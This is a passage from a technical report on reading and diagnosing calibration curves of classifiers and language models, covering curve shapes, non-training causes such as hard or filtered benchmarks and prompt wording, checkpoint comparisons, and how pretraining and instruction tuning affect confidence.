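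Extreme confidences can be well calibrated. After Hegeman and colleagues corrected their 94%-accurate classifier, more than 80% of its probabilities were either at most 10% or at least 90%, and its calibration was far better than before. A step-shaped curve is a distortion only if its clusters are off the diagonal. In language models, the suspected cause of this distortion is right-or-wrong rewards, which favour certainty. A later part of this report describes the training runs that test this.

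### Reading an algorithm from its curve

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning algorithms and found that different families had opposite distortions in their calibration curves. They trained each algorithm on 4,000 cases from each of eight yes/no problems, then drew the curves using separate test data. They tried many settings for each algorithm and plotted the version with the best calibration, before or after correction, so poorly chosen settings probably didn't cause the distortions.

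Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, produced an S-shaped calibration curve on seven of the eight problems. Almost all their predictions were in the middle of the range. On the eighth problem, the best version had stopped after only four rounds of training, and the same S appeared with more rounds. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest gap, also produced an S. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana observe that all the methods with a strong S belong to the "maximum margin" family, though this describes a shared trait more than it explains the S.

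Naive Bayes gave an inverse S because it treats every piece of evidence as independent, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once. Kull and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which k pieces of evidence are all copies of one perfectly calibrated probability. Naive Bayes multiplies the k identical odds together, so the curve has a slope of exactly 1/k. With two copies, a probability of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 90% (9 to 1), and the slope is 0.5, as in the first worked case above.

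Random forests had a milder S on several problems. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, and its average can be 0% only if every tree gives 0%. Noise in the trees can therefore only raise the average near 0% and lower it near 100%. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, still gives this explanation. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies the same effect in averages of people's forecasts. Logistic regression, which trains on the log score, was close to the diagonal, as the hypothesis about proper scoring rules predicts. The neural networks were also close to it, though those of 2005 were tiny by today's standards.

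These results support predicting a curve's shape from a known algorithm. Inferring the algorithm from the shape is less reliable, since boosted trees, support vector machines and random forests all produce an S for at least partly different reasons. The shape can also depend on details outside the learning algorithm. A support vector machine doesn't output probabilities, so Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1, which puts only the most extreme cases at the ends and may account for some of its S. Kull and colleagues report that AdaBoost, a standard form of boosting, gives scores that are too extreme, the opposite of the 2005 result for boosted trees. The two teams may have reached different results because they converted boosting's weighted votes into probabilities differently.

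For a language model, the corresponding details are the prompt and the kind of confidence. The table therefore lists possible causes to test against other evidence, and most of the shapes have several.

| Shape on the plot | Parameters | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse S (too extreme) | a below 1, b near 0 | Overfitting; counting the same evidence more than once; rewards that favour certainty |
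| S (too hedged) | a above 1, b near 0 | Averaging noisy forecasts; training on the probabilities of less accurate people; maximum-margin training |
| Bow below the diagonal (too high throughout) | a near 1, b below 0 | Events rarer than in the training data; a general lean toward "yes" |
| Bow above the diagonal (too low throughout) | a near 1, b above 0 | Events more common than in the training data; a general lean toward "no" |
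| Different bends at the two ends | a₁ and a₂ unequal | Extreme scores for one class and moderate scores for the other |
| Step (two clusters off the diagonal) | Fitted slope unreliable | Rewards that favour certainty |

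## Ruling out causes other than training

Several of the possible causes in that table lie outside training. Hard questions, a filtered benchmark, a faulty answer key, random error or an awkward prompt can distort a calibration curve even when training did not. An analyst should test for each of these before attributing the distortion to training.

### Difficult questions

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people's overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. On general-knowledge questions with two options, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of a set right and underconfident when they did better. Juslin, Winman and Olsson note in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that many psychologists came to regard this "hard–easy effect" as the main finding of their field.

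Language models show it too. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six chat models. They asked the models to state probabilities and analyzed only the questions that all 11 answered in a usable form. The table gives simple averages over the models.

| Question set | Right answers | Average confidence | Gap in points |
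|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The same model can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. GPT-4o got 93% of the reading questions right with 79% confidence, and 36% of the logic puzzles right with 86% confidence. Its training was the same in both cases, but an analyst with only one of the curves would look for a cause of underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on the task.

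These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. Average confidence rose by 46 points, from 34.2% for the 1-year range (the hardest) to 80.5% for the 20-year range (the easiest), while the true probability rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

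They also measured how strongly each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence fell in step with rising difficulty, and a coefficient near 1 means that it hardly changed. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Training seems to explain this gap, but memorization may contribute, since some reasoning models had apparently memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorization in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong signs of it in only one of 751 responses and still had a coefficient of 0.18.

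*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found a similar insensitivity. The models rated the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other problems were barely related to their success.

Part of the hard–easy effect comes from how it is measured. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a run of lucky answers makes a set of questions look easier and the person answering look underconfident. The ends of the confidence scale add to the effect, because random error near 100% can only lower the reported confidence. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for both problems, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20. LifeEval avoids the first problem because it uses probabilities from life tables rather than a sample of outcomes.

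An analyst can test whether question difficulty explains a curve's shape by drawing separate curves for easy and hard questions, sorted by other models' accuracy. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated overall will look underconfident on the easy half and overconfident on the hard half if the sorting uses information that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. The height of its overall curve then depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. A fair comparison of two models needs questions on which they are about equally accurate.

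### Questions that earlier models missed

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and misses 200, and the makers of a benchmark keep only those 200. A sibling model also answers all 1,000 at 80% confidence and gets 800 right, but it misses 60% of the 200 that were kept. On the benchmark it is right only 40% of the time, so it looks overconfident by 40 points even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original questions.

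The filter kept 10% of the sibling's right answers (80 of 800) and 60% of its wrong ones (120 of 200), which cut the odds of being right to a sixth, from 4:1 to 2:3. If a filter does this at every level of confidence, the slope of the curve stays at 1 and the intercept becomes ln(1/6), or −1.79. Answers given with 90% confidence are then right 60% of the time, and those given with 50% confidence are right 14% of the time. Selection should therefore appear mainly as a downward shift.

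Psychologists had this problem long before language models existed. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from selected general-knowledge questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference, because among question sets with 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 percentage points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

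The best-known filtered benchmark for language models is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question went on to human review only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. The first eight models in the results answered 3% to 13% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors of 73 to 89 points, measured as a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. The filter partly explains the low accuracy, as Phan and colleagues note, and must also have raised the calibration errors.

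Selection probably doesn't explain all of the error, though. About 19% of the attempts defeated the screening models, so none of those models can have been right on much more than 81% of them. A calibrated model's average confidence on its misses can't exceed its overall accuracy, because it misses its high-confidence answers less often. A calibrated screening model would therefore have averaged at most about 81% confidence on the surviving questions, and would have come close to that only if it gave nearly every question the same confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% and error of 89 points imply an average confidence of at least about 80%.

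Newer models do better. In late November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right 55% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. The second entry and the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, about 46%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. The same filter applied to all three, so the filter alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

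A filter like this also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to them counts as a miss. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. On questions where the problem or answer was corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. On the full set of text questions, the error fell only from 45 to 36. The checks relied partly on models' answers, which may favour the models slightly, but human experts made the final decisions.

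Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case of selection, because everyone who has tried them has failed. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a model that estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it solved nine. It solved 5% of those it rated at about 53%, 18% of those at about 72%, and three of the eight at about 83%. In log-odds, these points lie 3.1, 2.5 and 2.1 below the diagonal. If the model's only fault were over-extremity, the gap would be near zero at 53% and grow at higher probabilities. The pattern looks much more like a downward shift, which selection would produce, though nine successes are too few to establish the curve's shape.

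The most direct test for selection is to repeat the measurement on questions that nobody screened with a model, ideally a random sample from a defined population. If the shift disappears, it came from how the benchmark's questions were selected.

### Changed base rates

The base rate of an event is how often it happens overall. Suppose a model is calibrated on a set of claims where half are true, and an analyst then tests it on a set where only 20% are. If true claims look the same as before, and so do false ones, the change multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the same factor at every confidence level. That factor is the ratio of the new base odds to the old. The old odds were 1 to 1 and the new ones are 1 to 4, so the factor is 0.25. A stated 80% now corresponds to 50%, and a stated 50% to 20%. On a log-odds scale, the calibration curve still has a slope of 1, but its intercept is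 −1.39.

HaluEval could produce such a shift. Its prompt describes a supplied answer as the model's own and asks for the probability that it is right. Nearly half of the supplied answers were deliberately false, so a model that usually answers such questions correctly would start from too high a base rate. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, while 52% of the answers were right. But GPT-o3's confidence averaged 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02. The prompt included a passage that a model could use to check the answer, so the unusual base rate didn't make overconfidence inevitable.

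If multiplying the model's stated odds by the ratio moves the points on the curve to the diagonal, a changed base rate is enough to explain the miscalibration. It would not be enough to explain the heart-disease model's failure in Innsbruck, because the correction would raise predicted risks that were already too high.

### Random error in the reports

Random error in reported probabilities flattens a calibration curve, even if the judgments behind the reports are accurate. A report of 90% may come from a lower judgment with an upward error or a higher judgment with a downward error. Judgments become rarer toward the extremes, so the lower judgment is the more common source, and events reported at 90% happen less than 90% of the time, an effect called regression to the mean.

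The slope follows from a short derivation. Let T be the log-odds that a perfectly calibrated report would have, with mean m and variance V across questions. The actual report is R = T + e, where e is a random error with mean 0 and variance N. The error is unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and R is V, while the variance of R is V + N. The best straight-line prediction of T from R therefore has

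slope a ≈ V/(V + N)

intercept b ≈ (1 − a)m

If V is 2 and N is 1, the slope is 0.67. When m is 0, a stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which the slope shrinks to 1.46, or about 81%. This is approximate because answers stated at 90% have a range of true probabilities, and averaging them pulls the result further toward 50%. If T and e are normally distributed, the average is about 78%.

The curve crosses the diagonal at m, which need not be 50%. If a model's typical answer has an 80% chance of being right, noise makes the answers it gives with 90% confidence look overconfident and those it gives with 60% confidence look underconfident.

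The same data can also appear to show the opposite distortion. In the example, reports on events with a true probability of 90% would average about 87%, which looks like hedging. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies, and the same data seemed to show overconfidence when grouped by reported probability and underconfidence when grouped by true probability. LifeEval's comparison by difficulty groups responses in the second way, so its finding that confidence varies too little doesn't imply that a calibration curve from the same responses has a slope above 1.

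To test for noise, the analyst asks the model several times how confident it is in the same answer, then averages the log-odds. If the model would otherwise repeat itself exactly, the analyst paraphrases the question each time. Averaging k independent reports divides the noise variance N by k, so five reports would raise the slope in the example from 0.67 to 0.91. If the slope barely changes, random error of this kind isn't the main cause. The test can't detect an error that recurs on every repeat.

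### The wording of the prompt

Kim and Kang's experiment showed that a different prompt can turn underconfidence into overconfidence on identical answers. Smaller prompt changes can also affect calibration. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) searched the written reasoning of nine models for phrases associated with high token-probability confidence, then told each model to avoid its five most strongly associated phrases. Phi-4 mini's ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128, while its accuracy stayed at about 65%.

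They conclude that suppressing such phrases can calibrate a model without hurting its performance, but when a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was given the same instruction, its accuracy fell from 62% to 25% as its ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079. Telling Phi-4 mini to use the phrases lowered its ECE to 0.132, almost as much as telling it to avoid them did, and its accuracy fell to 25%. This makes it doubtful that the phrases themselves caused the overconfidence. The results do show that adding one instruction can change the ECE by more than 0.15 with no change in training.

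Drawing the curve under several reasonable prompts is a sensible precaution. If changing the prompt shifts one model's curve by more than the difference between two models' curves, that difference is weak evidence about training.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

The best way to isolate the effect of training is to hold all these causes as constant as possible. The analyst takes successive checkpoints of one model, such as the copies of Olmo 3 saved at the end of each stage, and gives each one the same questions and prompt. For each checkpoint, the analyst records the same kind of confidence and fits a slope and an intercept. The change in these two numbers from one checkpoint to the next is the evidence about the training stage between them.

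Suppose a base model has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.80, and its instruction-tuned successor has a slope of 0.60 and the same intercept. Only the fall in slope is evidence about the tuning, and it is what would happen if tuning had multiplied every log-odds by about 1.6. The intercept was already −0.80 before tuning, perhaps because the questions were hard or the answer key had errors. An analyst who saw only the tuned model might attribute both numbers to tuning.

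To check whether chance could explain the change, the analyst draws many random samples from the questions, with replacement, and refits both checkpoints' calibration curves to each sample. The spread of the differences between the two curves shows how uncertain the change is. Much of the sampling error cancels because both checkpoints answer the same questions.

The same questions may be easier for a later checkpoint, which may answer more of them correctly. The two checkpoints may also choose different answers, so "the answer is right" refers to different events. With multiple-choice questions, the analyst can avoid this mismatch by plotting the probability that each checkpoint gives to every option. The questions should also come from a set that nobody screened with any of the checkpoints or a close relative, because the screening would make that checkpoint look worse than the others.

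The prompt is harder to hold constant because the same change of prompt can affect a tuned model more than its base version, as Kim and Kang found. A change in slope is more convincing if it has the same sign under several prompts, including some written as plain text for the base model to continue. Token probabilities are usually the most practical measure for the whole sequence, since a base model may not state a usable confidence.

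A clean difference between checkpoints shows which training stage changed the calibration curve, but not what about that stage changed it. A new stage usually brings new training data as well as a new objective, and either could move the curve. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same questions and change only the objective.

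## What pretraining does to the curve

The base model's curve is the baseline for any comparison between checkpoints. Theory suggests that this curve should be close to the diagonal, and in most measurements it is. The main exception is base models that reason step by step before answering, which are underconfident on mathematics.

### Why no easy correction should remain

The theory builds on the earlier example of a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Such a model could easily lower its log loss by becoming less confident. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proved the link between calibration and such improvements for yes/no predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to models that write text.

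In the extended version, the correction acts on whole responses. It takes every response that gives the model's favoured answer, in whatever wording, multiplies its probability by a factor e^τ, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number τ may differ between levels of confidence. If c is the confidence in the favoured answer and r is the share of those answers that are right, the correction changes the average log loss by

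ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − r·τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − r. The slope is positive for an overconfident model, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss, and negative for an underconfident model, so a slightly positive τ lowers it. If c equals r, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no value of τ lowers the loss. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this form lowers its loss, a condition called local loss optimality. In the example, the best τ is −0.44, which multiplies the probability of every response in the favoured group by 0.64.

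The condition is local because it compares the model only with adjusted versions of itself, so a calibrated model can still predict poorly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency.

The training pressure to correct an error also weakens near the diagonal. At 70% confidence, a gap of ten points adds 0.023 to the loss, but a gap of one point adds only about 0.0002, a hundredth as much. Removing the last point or two therefore barely lowers the loss.

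Minimizing a proper score doesn't always produce good calibration, as Błasiok and colleagues show with logistic regression. In their example, cases with outcome 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and an equal number with outcome 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two outcomes are equally likely, so the right probability is 50% throughout. But logistic regression can fit only a single S-shaped curve, so its probabilities rise steadily across that range. Even at the lowest log loss it can reach, it is badly miscalibrated, because it can't represent the correction it needs. A neural network could represent that correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained one to have learned it already.

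Good calibration on new text also requires that these corrections not lower the loss there, which fitting the training text does not guarantee. Image classifiers of the late 2010s often trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and many were overconfident on new images. This is the overfitting that medical statisticians suspect when they see a low slope. Large language models often see each piece of pretraining text only once, so their loss on training text is nearly the same as their loss on new text. Developers also stop training before the loss on held-out text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this is why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers.

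### What the model has to predict before it writes

A language model chooses one token at a time, so it can't reweight whole responses directly. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the equivalent change to each token. The model would have to multiply the probability of each candidate by

1 + (e^τ − 1)g

and then rescale, where g is the chance that the response will end up giving the favoured answer if that token comes next.

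Suppose the model gives its favoured answer, "Paris", a 70% chance and should lower it to 60%. A first token that commits the response to Paris has g = 1, so its multiplier is 0.64. A token that commits it to Rome has g = 0 and a multiplier of 1. The opening "It's" leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, so its multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, the token for Paris has lost a seventh of its probability, the token for Rome has gained a third, and "It's" is unchanged. If the response opens with "It's", the model has to make the correction at the next token.

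All this depends on g, so before it writes anything, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. A model can plausibly make this estimate for a trivia question, which takes little intermediate work to answer. It usually can't for a long calculation, because the result depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

Only part of this chain has a proof:

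- **Calibration and local loss optimality are equivalent.** Nakkiran and colleagues prove this in full. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error goes with a small possible improvement.
- **If a model can predict its own answers, the correction is easy to learn.** They prove a weaker claim, that a small circuit added to such a model could compute the corrected probabilities. Training might still fail to find that circuit.
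- **Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused.** This is an assumption. Its support is a theorem about a related case, in which training finds the best network of a given size.

The prediction also covers only the model's confidence in its favoured answer, not whether second choices given a 10% probability are right 10% of the time. It applies to questions that resemble the pretraining text, and the model must be able to tell different kinds of question apart. If it can't, overconfidence on trivia could offset underconfidence on arithmetic, and no correction applied equally to both would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

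### Evidence from single tokens

The first evidence came from BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models much smaller than today's. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained them with cross-entropy on labelled examples of three language tasks, so they weren't quite base models, and then tested them on each task. The ECE was 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points on new examples from the same source as the training examples, and 3.6 to 12.6 points on examples from other sources.

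Desai and Durrett also tested paraphrase detection, using models trained to judge whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. To calibrate these models on new Quora pairs, they had to divide the log-odds by about 1.4, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.7. For pairs of Twitter posts, the divisor was about 2.8 or 2.9, a slope of about 0.35, though accuracy fell by only three or four points. The slope halved with no change in training, so a low slope on unfamiliar text is weak evidence about the training objective.

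Kadavath and colleagues studied large base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Nakkiran and colleagues cite the study as finding that base models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions, that larger ones tend to be better calibrated, and that RLHF often makes calibration worse. They also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the effect of RLHF.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have since searched directly for simple corrections that pretraining had missed. They had 45 base checkpoints, with between 7 million and 72 billion parameters, predict each next token in 96 recent web texts. They then fitted a slope and an intercept to the probability of each model's top token on half of the texts, applied the correction to the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. The largest reduction in log loss was 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.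 For one checkpoint, the correction slightly increased the loss. More flexible corrections, which could change the probability of every token, reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

A small improvement from correction is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because correcting small errors yields little improvement. A gap of roughly two percentage points could produce the 0.044%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that another kind of correction might find errors that theirs missed. The ECE is easier to interpret. It was between 0.4 and 1.6 points for the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, each tested on about 90,000 predictions. On a test of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.4 points by chance, so the best of these models are hard to distinguish from perfect.

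Model size made a small difference at most. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the ECE was about 0.8 points lower for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the 0.5-billion-parameter one. For Qwen3, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Evidence from whole answers

Calibration on single tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on whole answers, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested using sampled confidence, with 50 responses per question. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets:

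- GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions selected to be hard for earlier GPT models

They used up to 10,000 questions from each set. Every prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated in the first two styles, but gives no reason to expect it of base models that reason step by step or of tuned models in any style.

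Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a phrase or a sentence. For example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with SmoothECE at a fixed amount of smoothing. Good calibration in both formats is good evidence for the theory, because sentences spread the probability over many more wordings than phrases do. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

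The base models' calibration errors showed no visible relationship with their accuracy, which Nakkiran and colleagues used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but it can still be well calibrated if its 50 responses vary more on the questions it tends to get wrong, because its confidence then falls along with its accuracy. In the earlier multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. One possible reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice question also tests whether the model can connect an answer with its letter.

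Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether the model can predict its own answers before it writes, a condition the prediction depends on. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K training problem and kept only the final answer from each. They then used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, to train a version of the model to give those answers immediately, including the wrong ones. On 2,000 held-out problems, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the LoRA version's predictions were from the original model's distribution of answers.

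The models whose answers were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones. The poorly predicted ones were those that reasoned step by step, plus the half-billion-parameter model answering in sentences, which links poor prediction to poor calibration even without reasoning. Still, the test covers only 15 combinations from one model family and one set of problems. The reasoning cases also account for most of the pattern, and something else about reasoning could have caused both problems.

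The probe requires no answer key, so an analyst could use it to decide whether a base model's curve should be near the diagonal before measuring the curve.

### Three versions of Mistral-7B

Most of those comparisons between base and tuned models combine several training stages. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of these stages by comparing three versions of one model: the base model (Mistral-7B-v0.1), an instruction-tuned version (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and a version with both instruction tuning and DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full). In their main comparison, they asked the models for answers in full sentences. The base model and the instruction-tuned version were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

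The scoring-rule hypothesis predicts this pattern, since pretraining and instruction tuning both use cross-entropy and DPO doesn't. The experiment is also close to the checkpoint comparison that a diagnosis needs. Only the tuned versions received a chat format and explicit instructions about style, but that can't explain the difference between the two tuned versions. The training data changed along with the objective, so the comparison is evidence that the DPO stage caused the difference, but it doesn't prove that the loss function was responsible.

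Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the comparison for short answers and for step-by-step reasoning, but they didn't test reasoning on the two factual sets. They also have no reasoning result for the base model on OpenMathInstruct-2, because the model didn't finish its responses within the length limit.

Other researchers agree that base models are better calibrated than their tuned versions, but they disagree that instruction tuning is harmless. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were better calibrated than the tuned versions on TriviaQA. It also plotted Olmo 2's intermediate checkpoints, and the model was worse calibrated than the base after every post-training stage. *SupportCal* (2026) found a similar advantage for base models on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

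The disagreement about instruction tuning may come from how confidence is measured. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 100%, the average is 75%, but the model gives the whole answer a probability of only 50%. Local loss optimality does not imply that this average is calibrated, so if a base model is calibrated on it, that is partly luck. A change after tuning could reflect changes in wording as well as in confidence.

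### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

When base models reasoned before answering, their curves on both mathematics sets were above the diagonal, which means they were underconfident. The theory allows for miscalibration here because the models can't predict their answers in advance, but it doesn't predict the direction. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to how the responses vary.

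Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a problem reach the right answer, and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 60%. On GSM8K, nearly all the most common answers were right, though often with a similarly weak plurality. The curve would therefore show nearly 100% accuracy at 60% confidence.

If a calibrated model answers trivia questions directly with 60% confidence, its most likely answer is wrong on four in ten of them, and drawing more responses wouldn't correct those errors. In the mathematics example, by contrast, the errors vary from one response to the next, so the vote removes them. A single response to these mathematics problems would still be right about 60% of the time, so 60% is a good estimate of its accuracy and is too low only for the answer that wins the vote.

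Cross-entropy doesn't reward this underconfidence. If the favoured answer is always right, raising its probability from 60% to nearly 100% would reduce log loss by about 0.51 per question, more than 20 times the reduction in the 70% example. The model doesn't make this improvement because it would need the result before doing the calculation.

On an ordinary plot, this underconfidence looks like the hedging one might expect from training on cautious forecasts. The simplest check is to have the same checkpoint answer directly, without reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were calibrated on the same mathematics sets when they did this, so their underconfidence came from how they answered rather than from a general tendency toward caution. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. An underconfident curve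 for a tuned model on easy mathematics is therefore poor evidence that its tuning rewarded caution.

### Entropy that drifts in long texts

Long passages can also make a base model too uncertain, even when there is no answer to mark right or wrong. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this by comparing the model's average log loss per token on human-written text with its entropy when it generates its own text. The entropy is the average of −ln of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it samples. A model is entropy calibrated if its log loss and entropy are equal.

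A calibrated model's entropy should match its average log loss on human text. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, its entropy is 0.61 nats. If the favoured token comes next in human text 70% of the time, the average log loss is also 0.61. If it comes next 90% of the time, the log loss is only 0.44, which is below the entropy because the model is underconfident.

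Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the start of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and let them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on the human-written versions stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own continuations kept rising, so the gap widened with length.

This is compatible with the excellent token calibration that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, because their models always predicted the next token of human text. A model that writes its own text must continue from its own mistakes. One odd token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes the model less certain of the next token and another odd token more likely. The same process could be scattering the answers of base models that reason at length, though neither study tests this.

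In ordinary prose, the drift barely shrinks as models get larger. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. In their prose datasets, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely lowers the chance. In their code dataset, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3 and a thousand times more data would cut the chance to about a tenth.

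The measured effect of model size was similar, with exponents of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, but the measurements make it unlikely that scale alone will soon fix the drift in prose.

Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more probable tokens, reduces the entropy and raises the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning does the same, and in the largest tuned models the entropy ends up below the log loss. The two averages must be equal at some point between too much entropy and too little, so a tuned model can pass this test even though it predicts human text worse than before.

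## What instruction tuning does to the curve

Instruction tuning uses the same log score as pretraining, so the scoring-rule hypothesis predicts it will leave the calibration curve near the diagonal. The curves of released chat models, however, are often far from the diagonal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives an ECE of 0.02 for the base version of Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro and 0.53 for the "instruct" version, though the two versions' accuracy differed by less than three points.

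Models labeled "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" have usually been through preference optimization or reinforcement learning as well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Under the same plain prompt, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. That difference reflects all of post-training. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning requires a checkpoint saved straight after it, and the evidence from such checkpoints is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral model was still well calibrated at that point, while Tan and colleagues' Olmo 2 was already worse calibrated than its base.

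### Calibrated to the demonstrations

Training with the log score calibrates a model to its training data, which in instruction tuning is the answers that demonstrators write. Suppose 90% of demonstrators give the same popular but wrong answer to a certain kind of question. A model gets the best possible log score by giving that answer a probability of 90%. The model is on the diagonal if the analyst marks its answers by whether they match a demonstrator's, but marking them by whether they are true puts the model at 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on these questions.

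Instruction tuning on correct demonstrations should leave a model calibrated. A model that can't tell which answer the demonstrator will give does best in training by matching each answer's probability to how likely the demonstrator is to give it. The answers it assigns 60% should therefore match the demonstrator's, and be right, 60% of the time. As in pretraining, this holds only for questions that resemble the training data, and only if the model hasn't overfitted.

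### Narrow and repeated data

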